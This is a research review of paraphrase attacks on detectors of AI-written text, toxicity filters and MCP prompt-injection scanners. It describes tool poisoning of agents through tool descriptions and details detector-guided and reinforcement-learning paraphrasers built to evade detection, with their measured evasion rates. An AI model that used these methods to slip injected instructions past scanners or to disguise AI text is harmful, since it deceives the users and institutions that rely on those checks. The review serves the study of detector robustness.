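# Language-model paraphrasing against text detectors, toxicity filters and prompt-injection scanners

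## What detectors judge and what a rewriter must keep

A text detector is a program that gives a score or verdict on whether a text belongs to an unwanted class. Universities use detectors to look for essays written by language models, and online platforms use them to filter toxic comments. Developers of AI agents use them to catch indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email or a web browser.

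Language models can also reword text quickly and cheaply, which makes paraphrase attacks on all of these detectors easier. In a paraphrase attack, someone rewords an unwanted text in ordinary readable language so that the detector misses it but the text still has its intended effect. The attacker may work without seeing the detector's output, or may submit each version to the detector and use the result to guide the next rewrite, which is called detector-in-the-loop rewriting.

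### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors compute a number for the text and compare it with a threshold. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a typical detector, which turns each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. A small classifier converts the embedding into a likelihood between 0 and 1 that the sentence is malicious, and the detector removes every sentence whose likelihood exceeds the threshold.

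Suppose a detector scores eight texts. The four harmless ones get 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the four unwanted ones get 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the four harmless texts, so its false positive rate is 25%. It passes one of the four unwanted texts, so its evasion rate is also 25%. If the threshold is raised to 0.75, the false positive rate falls to zero and the evasion rate rises to 50%.

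AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, is the chance that a random unwanted text scores higher than a random harmless one. The eight texts make 16 such pairs, and the unwanted text scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *WaveDetect* (2026) describes AUROC equivalently as the area under the curve that plots the share of unwanted texts caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

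AUROC can stay the same even when an attack succeeds. If a rewriter lowers the score of the text at 0.6 to 0.45, that text still outscores the same three harmless texts, so AUROC stays at 0.81. But at a threshold of 0.5, the evasion rate doubles to 50%. A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and catch almost nothing when it may flag only 1% of human texts, so *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, leads with the share of AI-written texts caught at that setting. A high catch rate can mislead too if the false-alarm rate is left out. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a rule engine that watched agents at run time caught every attack but also raised an alarm on every harmless session, and its AUROC was about 0.57.

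In practice the operator picks a tolerable false positive rate and derives the threshold from harmless texts alone. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives the rule. With 1,000 human-written texts and a target of 1%, the operator sorts the scores from low to high and sets the threshold at the 990th, so that at most ten texts score above it. The target holds only for texts like the ones in the sample. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) applied a threshold set on 200-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 10-token passages, and the detector Binoculars flagged 29% of the human-written ones. A reported evasion rate therefore means little without the detector's actual false positive rate on comparable harmless text.

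### What makes the verdict true

Paraphrase here means readable rewording in the same language as the original. Look-alike letters, invisible characters, encodings and translation are different techniques. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) also treats encoding, language switching and invisible characters as separate classes.

Every paraphrase attack has a payload, the part of the text that does what the attacker wants and must survive the rewording. The payload depends on what the detector is meant to detect.

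The label "AI-written" describes where a text came from, so two identical paragraphs can carry different labels if a person wrote one and a model generated the other. An essay generated by one model is still AI-written after a second model rewords it, however much the wording changes. The rewriter must keep the essay's facts and argument, make sure it still answers the question, and leave the prose good enough to hand in. It can change everything else, including the word choices and sentence rhythms that the detector relies on. The label is less clear when authorship is mixed, for instance when a model polishes a person's draft, and benchmark designers have to choose a convention for how to label such texts.

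Toxicity depends on what a text conveys to a reader, so the rewriter must keep the insult. If a rewording is so mild that nobody would take offence, the filter is right to pass it, and it doesn't count as an evasion. Measuring an evasion rate for toxic speech therefore requires judging whether the reworded text is still toxic, and people disagree about that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use hate speech as an example of a contested concept and argue that nobody can state how accurate a judge is without a precise definition of the behaviour in question.

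Whether a prompt-injection detector's verdict is correct depends on what the text makes an agent do. A sentence asking for a bank transfer is an ordinary request if the user wanted an invoice paid and a hijack if the user wanted the invoice summarised. Liu and colleagues' detector therefore takes the user's request into account. They compute an embedding of the request together with the whole document, compute it again with one sentence missing, and give the classifier the difference along with that sentence's own embedding. A rewriter must preserve the effect on the agent, whether or not a person would find the new version alarming or even notice it. Researchers can check the effect by running the agent, which is a firmer test than asking readers whether they feel insulted, but the result holds only for the agent they ran. Training data is often labelled without this check. Liu and colleagues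 label a sentence malicious because they inserted it, whether or not any agent would obey it.

These differences affect whether a detector could judge a text by its meaning and ignore its wording. A paraphrased insult must still be insulting, and a paraphrased injection must still convey its instruction to the agent, so in both cases the meaning the attacker has to keep is evidence against the text. The meaning of an AI-written essay is not evidence that AI wrote it, because a person could have written an essay with the same content.

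### How a tool description reaches an agent

Injected instructions can appear in a web page, an email or the text that describes a tool to an agent. Much of that text now travels over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. The paper also cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which the share of usage going to tools that change something in the world, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% by February 2026.

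MCP has three parts. The host is the application in front of the user, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs clients, and each client keeps up a connection to one server, which offers tools. An exchange goes as follows:

- The user adds a server to the host, and the client asks it for a list of its tools.
- The server returns the list. Under the official Model Context Protocol specification each entry includes a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema of the inputs it expects.
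- The agent framework, which is the code between the protocol and the model, copies the descriptions into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers.
- The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server runs the tool and sends back a result, which also enters the context.

The model cannot see a tool's code and chooses tools entirely by their descriptions, as *TRUSTDESC* (2026) points out. It also reads all the descriptions before choosing any tool. A description can therefore distort how the agent uses somebody else's tool, for example by changing the recipient of an email, even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) demonstrates this case. Placing manipulative text in a tool's metadata is called tool poisoning.

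The protocol does little to stop it. Under the specification, clients must distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, unless they trust the server, and a person should be able to refuse any tool call. The specification doesn't limit what a tool's description may contain. Shaikh and Montaruli traced the code of eleven agent frameworks and found that all of them passed descriptions to the model unchecked.

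### How scanners read tool descriptions

A scanner is a detector that reads tool descriptions and other metadata before the agent uses the tool. The simplest scanners search for patterns. Cisco's MCP scanner, in its offline mode, checks descriptions and input schemas against ten sets of rules for suspicious strings. Plain keyword matching would also flag a description that warns against hidden instructions, so the scanner in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) adds conditions that exempt defensive wording. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine false alarms were descriptions that referred the agent to a related tool.

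Other scanners use a small classifier trained on examples, or prompt a language model to judge the text. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines both with pattern matching. Text that passes the pattern stage goes to a classifier made by fine-tuning an existing embedding model on attack examples. A language model then labels the description safe, unsafe or unsure. If the label is unsure, the system uses the classifier's score instead, with an example threshold of 0.45.

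On Xing and colleagues' test set, the patterns alone had an evasion rate of 61%, though nearly 98% of their alarms were correct. Adding the classifier cut the evasion rate to 6%, with 96% of alarms correct. Xing and colleagues then added the language-model judge partly to reduce false alarms, but it produced more of them. Across the eight models tested as judge, the evasion rate averaged about 1.5%, while the share of correct alarms fell to between 62% and 92%. All these figures come from static attacks, which are fixed in advance, and the classifier had trained on examples from the same collection. They don't measure evasion by adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

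A language-model judge can detect meaning that no pattern captures, but it is limited to what the description contains. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces the false positives of Cisco's judge to this limit, because the judge reads descriptions and not code, and so labels tools with legitimately powerful functions unsafe. Scanners also differ a good deal in what they flag. *After the Party* (2026) ran three of them over a registry of agent skills, which are packages of instructions closely related to MCP tools. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three covered, or 38%, so a text that evades one scanner may well not evade another.

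### What the attacker can see

How far a rewriter can adapt depends on what comes back from the detector. From most access to least, the levels are:

- Model weights. The attacker holds a copy of the detector and can calculate how a change in its input moves the score. This is less decisive for text than it sounds, because the calculation may point to an embedding that no actual sentence has.
- Scores. The attacker gets a number for each submission and can tell that a new wording is an improvement even while the detector still flags it.
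- Verdicts with reasons. MCP-Shield, for instance, gives its findings in readable prose, according to Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*. An explanation can show which passage caused the alarm.
- Bare verdicts. The attacker learns only whether the detector flagged the text, and two failed versions look equally bad.
- No answers at all. The attacker can tune the text on a surrogate, a model run privately in place of the real one, and hope for transfer, which is success against the real one too.

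Attackers who target agents often get a less clear signal than a detector's verdict. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the detector nor its threshold and can only try texts on the defended agent. When the agent does nothing, the detector may have removed the instruction, or the model may have received it and ignored it.

The query budget is the number of answers an attacker can get from the real detector, regardless of the kind of answer. A scanner that anyone can download and run offline sets no limit on that number.

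### Two meanings of "attack success rate"

Papers on detectors often use "attack success rate" for the share of texts that a detector let through. Papers on agents use it for the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. If a detector passes 80 of 100 injected texts and the agent then obeys 20 of those 80, the rate is 80% by the first definition and 20% by the second. This report uses "evasion rate" for the first measure and "attack success rate" only for the second.

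Papers may count the same event differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The lower-scoring method got one response per request, while the higher-scoring method got 392 and needed only one to succeed. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>). The gap between the scores is therefore little evidence of which method is better. Rewriting in a loop raises the same problem because every round is another try. A fair test would give blind rewording as many tries as rewording with feedback.

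Errors by the judge also distort the count. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because its errors lean in different directions for the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. What counts as an agent carrying out an attack also varies. Of the 2,113 successes that Shaikh and Montaruli recorded, 255 ended with secret data verifiably arriving at the attacker's address. In most of the others, the evidence was a tool call issued by the agent.

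## Paraphrasing AI-written text without feedback from the detector

A student who rewords a chatbot's essay before handing it in usually can't see how the university's detector scores it. This makes the rewording a static attack, in which the student runs a paraphraser without using the detector's score to adjust the result. Published results for static attacks range from almost complete evasion to almost none, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the detectors measure.

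### How rewording disturbs the signals

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model favours likely words, so other language models find its output easy to predict too. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>))

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a reference model gives each token after reading the ones before it, averaged over the whole text. A low value means the text is predictable. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Under GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the median perplexity was 26.4 for the human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's. Perplexity alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.9.

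DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, uses likelihood in another way. It makes small changes to the text and checks how far the likelihood falls. Model-generated text, unlike most human text, tends to sit near a local peak, where nearly any change makes it less likely under the model that wrote it. Paraphrasing with a second model moves the text away from that peak by introducing words the first model wouldn't have picked.

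Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. They learn the differences between the two groups in the training data, which may be specific to certain models or subjects. Rewording can produce text unlike anything in that data, and classifiers are sensitive to such shifts even without an attack. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, the best classifiers had an AUROC above 0.99 on texts like their training data, but detectors of every kind did worse when trained on one collection and tested on another, typically by 5 to 30 points.

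A watermark needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model. In a widely used design, the model splits its vocabulary pseudo-randomly into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, using the previous token as the seed, and favours the green ones. The detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an ordinary text of 300 tokens has about 150 green ones, and only about 1% of such texts have more than 170. A watermarked text of the same length has about 240 if the model picks green tokens 80% of the time.

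Replacing a word removes its colour and also changes the split for the next word, so the watermark survives only where two neighbouring tokens are both unchanged. If half of these pairs remain, the count falls to about 195, still well above 170. The paraphraser has to break up four pairs in five to bring it down to 168. A watermark should therefore withstand light rewording better than a likelihood test does. The paraphraser must also be a different model from the watermarked one, or its output will carry the watermark too.

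### DIPPER

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early experiment on all three signals in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewords whole paragraphs, whereas most paraphrasers at the time worked one sentence at a time and ignored the surrounding text.

The training data came from foreign novels with more than one English translation. Krishna and colleagues matched the sentences of two translations, shuffled the sentences from one, and trained the model to reproduce the other from them. Each of the 6.3 million training pairs came with two numbers, which measured how much the vocabulary and the order differed. Users of the finished model set these numbers to control how far the paraphrase departs from the original.

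In the main test, three language models continued Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, and DIPPER paraphrased each continuation once. Every detector ran at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of GPT-2 XL's texts that each detector caught.

| Detector | Original text | Light paraphrase | Heaviest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
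| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

Paraphrasing raised DetectGPT's evasion rate from 30% to 95%. Even the light paraphrase, which changed roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, caused most of the increase. The watermark was the most robust to paraphrasing, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Krishna and colleagues also used an automatic similarity score to check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's text, 94% scored above the average for pairs of human translations. For text from GPT-3.5, the largest model in the test, 88% did.

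These results are now mostly of historical interest because AI-written text had little need of paraphrasing to evade most of these detectors. The drop from 70.3% to 4.6% applies to text from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and DetectGPT was already failing on larger models. It caught 14.3% of unparaphrased text from a 13-billion-parameter model and, at a 1% false positive rate, none from GPT-3.5. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

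### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

The watermark still caught more than half of DIPPER's output. One could run the paraphraser again on its own output, but Krishna and colleagues expected this to change the text's meaning too much. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tried up to five rounds on passages of about 300 tokens based on news articles. They paraphrased with either DIPPER or a small chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

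Paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked texts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 99.3% to 9.7%. The detection rate of a trained classifier from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%. For detectors based on likelihood, AUROC dropped from 0.965 to 0.252. A value that far below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the paraphrased AI texts as more human than the human-written ones. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix this, because the detector would then pass unparaphrased AI text.

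Crowd workers rated how well each round of paraphrasing preserved the content, on a scale from 1 to 5. With DIPPER, 70% of passages got a 4 or 5 after the first round and 61% after the fifth. The 77% quoted in the paper's introduction is the figure for the second round, and the average over all five is 70%. The share was higher with LLaMA-2, falling from 92% to 80%. Ratings for grammar and general quality stayed above 80% throughout with both paraphrasers.

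Sadasivan and colleagues also tested whether a model could still answer questions from the paraphrased passages. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95.5% with DIPPER and didn't change with LLaMA-2. Perplexity, which they report as another measure of quality, rose from 5.2 to 8.7 with DIPPER and to 10.5 with LLaMA-2. It is a doubtful measure of lost quality here, because human text has a higher perplexity than AI text, so part of the rise comes from evading the detector.

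How much the lost content matters depends on what the text is for. A spammer can tolerate two in five passages falling short on content. A student needs the essay's argument to be complete, but can read the paraphrase and repair it. An attacker without feedback from the detector also has to choose the number of paraphrasing rounds in advance, and may lose quality to unnecessary rounds.

### Searching a record of past outputs

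The meaning of an essay is no evidence by itself that AI wrote it. Krishna and colleagues' defence gets around this by adding a record. The company that runs the model stores everything the model generates. When somebody submits a text for checking, the system compares it with every stored output and flags it if the closest match is similar enough:

score(y′) = max<sub>i</sub> cos(y′, y<sub>i</sub>), flagged if the score exceeds a threshold

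Here y′ is the embedding of the submitted text, each y<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of a stored output, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings align. The comparison doesn't depend on the text's style. Krishna and colleagues argue that, for this reason, it isn't subject to Sadasivan and colleagues' theoretical bound on detection, which a later section examines.

The method worked better when it matched words than when it matched meaning, although the paper describes it as a search by meaning. The paper compares an embedding model with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. On a store of 9,000 outputs from three models, BM25 caught 95.2% of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's text, and the embedding model caught 75.4%. This is probably because a paraphraser can't change names, figures and technical terms without damaging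 the content, and BM25 gives these rare words a lot of weight.

Krishna and colleagues then enlarged the store from one million outputs to 15 million. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of paraphrases that BM25 caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% in a collection based on old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. The loss on Wikipedia matters because a popular chatbot can produce 15 million answers within days, and each one added to the store makes it more likely that a human text will resemble something in it. BM25 also needed about 50 words to work well, and with only 20 it caught less than a quarter of paraphrases.

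Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about five terabytes a month in 2023. The more serious difficulties are these:

- The store covers one company's outputs. Anyone who generates the text with an openly available model on their own computer leaves no record.
- Outputs can contain private information, and a service that reveals whether a text resembles a stored one reveals something about other people's conversations.
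- A match doesn't establish who did the thinking. If a writer asks a chatbot to polish her own draft, the polished version goes into the store, and the original draft may match it.

Recursive paraphrasing weakens this defence too. Sadasivan and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. Each round replaces some of the remaining shared words and shifts the meaning a little. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) measured this kind of drift on 100 human texts that a small model paraphrased ten times. The average cosine distance from the originals rose from 0.085 in the early rounds to 0.134 by the tenth. Even after recursive paraphrasing, the search caught far more than the watermark's 9.7%. It is the only one of these methods that gets harder to evade as the attacker preserves more of the content.

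### Rewording that fails to help

More recent benchmarks suggest that blind paraphrasing works less well. For PADBen, a benchmark built specifically to test it, Zha and colleagues generated text with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had language models paraphrase it up to three times, and ran eleven detectors on the results. The strongest detector was RADAR, which was trained in competition with a paraphraser. Its AUROC was about 0.80 both on the original AI text and after three rounds of paraphrasing.

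At a false positive rate of 1%, RADAR caught only about 6% of the AI text, with or without paraphrasing. Zha and colleagues put more emphasis on an AUROC of 0.91, which measures how well the detector can tell a human text from an AI text when given one of each. A university checking an essay has no matching human version to compare it with.

Most of the other detectors were close to guessing even before paraphrasing. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, fell from 0.67 to 0.57, and Binoculars from 0.58 to 0.43. These were hard conditions, because the samples were single sentences and the detectors ran with their default settings. The results don't show how the same detectors would do on an essay.

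PADBen also tests whether a detector can tell if the original of a model-paraphrased text was written by a person or a model, a question that a university might care about more. RADAR's AUROC on single texts was only about 0.63, so paraphrasing largely hid who had written the original. It was much less effective at hiding that a model had been involved.

Baidya and colleagues found that rewording can even make AI-written text easier to detect. They took 200 AI-written answers from each of two question-and-answer collections and had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewrite them lightly in a more informal style. A second, heavier rewrite started from the light version. Five trained classifiers scored all the versions against the same human answers.

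After the light rewrite, AUROC rose in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. Baidya and colleagues attribute the increases to the small paraphrasing model adding its own habits to those already in the text. They claim there were no exceptions, but in their results DistilBERT fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on HC3, the collection of ChatGPT answers. The heavier rewrite lowered most of the scores, but no classifier fell below an AUROC of 0.857 on HC3.

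The detectors are weaker than that floor suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT caught 99.5% of the original AI-written HC3 answers but only 67.5% after the heavy rewrite. The classifier ELECTRA still caught 89%, but it gave the human answers an average score of 0.41, which suggests many false alarms. On the other collection, the classifier DeBERTa was close to useless even before any rewriting, with an AUROC of 0.53.

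The difference from DIPPER's results probably has a lot to do with how the paraphrasers were trained. DIPPER learned to write like human translators. A chat model asked to sound informal still writes like a chat model, and the classifiers were trained on such text. Baidya and colleagues used only one small rewriter and text from older models, so their result can't be generalized to a stronger or purpose-built paraphraser.

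### Commercial detectors and humanizers

Companies now sell paraphrasers, which they call humanizers, and advertise them as a way to make AI text pass as human. These tools mainly have to evade commercial detectors, which are much better than open ones at recognising unaltered AI text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on unaltered text that models had written from a simple prompt. According to The Decoder, none missed more than 0.7% of it. On 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Detection got worse when the models had samples of a particular author's writing to imitate, so an attacker may not need a paraphraser.

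Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the same three products against the humanizer StealthGPT. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to excerpts from novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They ran all the AI passages through StealthGPT on its default settings. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages and missed slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones. GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories.

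Pangram flagged none of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5, so its result didn't come from flagging everything. At the same threshold, an open-source classifier in the study flagged 95% of the human passages.

In a later study, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about Pangram. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts, two by editing the abstract and one by writing it afresh from the article. They then put everything through Undetectable AI, another humanizer. Among the versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, this raised the share that evaded Pangram from 13.5% to 96.6% and the share that evaded GPTZero from 38.4% to 96.1%. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern chatbots.

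The most obvious difference between the two studies is the humanizer. StealthGPT and Undetectable AI are separate products, and a detector's success against one is little evidence of success against the other, possibly because of how detectors are trained. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), written by employees of Pangram's developer, reports that a detector recognised the output of humanizers, while keeping false alarms low, after humanized text was added to its training data. A detector trained this way should do well against humanizers that resemble the ones in its training data, but Karr and colleagues' result suggests that it sometimes fails against new ones. Their study also came almost a year later, and detectors and humanizers both change quickly. Jabarian and Imas expected an arms race and warned that their figures wouldn't last.

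A product's name may not identify the version a study tested. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, tested two versions of Pangram, the standard model and a newer one trained on humanized text. Researchers also count unclear verdicts differently. Russell and colleagues gave no credit when Pangram answered "Possibly AI", and Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI text as a miss. These choices can change an evasion rate by some percentage points.

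They can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Jabarian and Imas's results and those of Karr and colleagues, and neither can the threshold. Pangram's average score on the humanized recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04, so a somewhat lower threshold would have caught few more of them. The type of text could have contributed, since abstracts are short and formal, but Pangram had worked on reviews that were even shorter.

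Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the abstracts' scientific meaning. The average text grew from 180 to 229 words and its vocabulary became less varied, so the humanizer did more than swap synonyms. If some of the abstracts no longer reported their findings correctly, the 96% figure overstates how often the humanizer produced a usable text that evaded the detector.

In the same study, the flags were a poor guide to misconduct. Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had only edited and GPTZero flagged 48%, but each flagged under 4% of the AI versions after they were humanized. A student who asks a chatbot to improve her own paragraph is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole text and then pays for a humanizer. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini for more than grammar corrections, so lighter edits might be flagged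 less often.

A student who pays for the humanizer Undetectable AI never sees a score from the university's detector, but the product's makers may have used detector feedback to develop it. They can buy access to commercial detectors and adjust the rewriting until the output passes. The product is proprietary, and Karr and colleagues could not establish how it achieves its results.

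## Rewriting AI-written text with the detector's score as a guide

Anyone who can run a detector can use its scores to guide a model's word choices as it paraphrases, or as a reward for training a paraphraser that later works without a detector. Both methods have reduced detection much more than paraphrasing without the scores did in the same tests, but some of the largest reductions came from text that had lost much of its meaning.

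### Choosing each word by the detector's score

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, replaced the random draw with a choice based on a detector's score:

- An ordinary chat model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, receives the AI-written text and an instruction to reword it. It proposes up to 50 likely next tokens.
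- The program adds each candidate to the paraphrase written so far and runs the detector on every result.
- The program keeps the candidate with the most human-looking score and moves on to the next token, until the paraphrase is finished.

Neither model needs training. Every candidate is a token the chat model rated as plausible, which helps keep the text readable.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 AI-written texts from MAGE, a broad collection of human and AI writing, and on 2,000 watermarked ones. They ran eight detectors, each at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when the rewriting was guided by the larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, an old classifier trained on text from GPT-2. The MAGE detector is a classifier trained on MAGE, and GLTR scores text by how highly a language model ranks each word.

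| Detector | Original text | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Watermark, green list changes at each token | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Watermark, fixed green list | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
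| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Rewriting guided by a detector's score reduced the average share of AI-written texts caught from 47% to 8%, whereas plain paraphrasing by the same chat model reduced it only to 28%. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the average relative drop of 87.9%, which gives equal weight to detectors that caught few texts to begin with. RADAR's relative drop of 64%, for example, is a fall from 12.4% to 4.4%. Only the MAGE detector and the two watermarks caught at least a third of the original texts.

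GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the guided paraphrases slightly lower in quality than the plain ones, with averages of about 4.5 and 4.75 out of 5. Cheng and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant because the error bars are large. But those bars show the spread of individual ratings, and with at least 100 texts in each group, a gap of a quarter of a point is unlikely to be chance. The loss of quality is still small compared with the drop in detection.

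### Why the text also evades other detectors

The choice of guide made little difference. With any of four detectors as the guide, the average relative drop across all eight detectors was between 81% and 88%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors must all learn roughly the same picture of human writing to avoid too many false alarms, so text that one detector scores as human should score as human on the others too. They don't test this intuition.

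A narrower explanation applies only to detectors that measure predictability. The program picks each token by its detector score, so it often picks one to which the chat model gave a fairly low probability, and the text becomes less predictable. Average perplexity was 9.3 for plain paraphrases, between 14.3 and 17.1 for guided ones, and 15.0 for human texts. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR flag text that is too predictable, so they should miss guided paraphrases whichever detector is the guide. Choosing at random among the 50 candidate tokens might have some of the same effect, and would be a useful control.

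The guiding detector doesn't check for watermarks, and most of the drop in watermark detection came from the paraphrasing itself. Without any guidance, paraphrasing cut detection of the watermark with a changing green list from 100% to 29.5%. Detection of the watermark with a fixed list fell less, presumably because replacing a word there doesn't change whether the next word is on the green list.

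### Training a paraphraser on the score

The second use of feedback is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high reward. *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) describes using a detector's output as the reward to train a soft prompt, a set of numbers that steers a language model as a written prompt would, until the model's output passed as human. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues used detector scores as rewards in 2024 to train the text generator itself.

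Recent systems train a paraphraser using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The paraphraser produces a group of rewrites, often eight, for each AI-written text. The detector scores them all, and training makes the rewrites that scored better than the group's average more likely in future. For example, if four rewrites get AI probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, averaging 0.75, training favours the last one even if the detector still flags it. If the detector gave only a verdict and flagged all four, training couldn't tell which was best. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it doesn't start producing gibberish.

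David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained six paraphrasers, each using a single detector's scores as the reward. Four of the detectors were the commercial services GPTZero, Winston.ai, Sapling and Originality.ai. On 300 AI-written news summaries, each paraphraser evaded its own target between 92% and 100% of the time. The same model trained on the same data without a detector reward evaded Originality.ai 18% of the time, compared with 94% for the version trained on Originality.ai's scores. The finished system generates eight candidates and keeps the one with the lowest detector score. If the comparison model had only one try, part of the gap comes from this selection.

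The evasion rates also depend on the detectors' thresholds. Originality.ai's AUROC on the paraphrases written to evade it was still 0.80, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

Transfer varied far more than in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The paraphraser trained against Originality.ai evaded the other five detectors 95% of the time on average, while the one trained against OpenAI's RoBERTa detector managed only about 20%. One likely reason is that the RoBERTa detector had already classified every unparaphrased AI text as human, so its scores gave the paraphraser little to learn from.

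In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphraser with a reward for evading two detectors, RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT. The reward also included similarity to the original text, weighted 0.1 against 1.0 for evasion. They kept two other detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, out of training to test whether the evasion transferred. At a 1% false positive rate, the average share of AI text that the four detectors caught fell from 45.0% to 2.4%, compared with 28.4% when the same base model paraphrased without this training. Among the detectors kept out of training, the share fell from 36.7% to 0.2% for Binoculars and from 84.3% to 8.9% for MAGE. Once trained, the paraphraser writes one version of each text without consulting a detector.

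However, the text it writes is odd, with a perplexity of 149 compared with 27 for the original AI text. Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.055, which means the detector almost always rated a paraphrase as more human than actual human writing. A detector that flagged both unusually high and unusually low scores might catch many of these paraphrases.

When Wang and colleagues tested the StealthRL paraphraser, its output evaded RADAR only 1% of the time, compared with 28% for the original AI text. This counts against the idea that good detectors share a single standard for human writing, because the same rewrite can score as more human on one detector and less human on another.

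### DEPO: evasion with a limit on changed wording

A fixed weight is a crude way to protect meaning, because nobody knows in advance how much similarity a given weight will buy. Wang and colleagues' method, DEPO (Detector Evasion Policy Optimization), sets a minimum instead:

maximise E[1 − P(y)] − β·KL, subject to E[BERTScore(x, y)] ≥ 0.85

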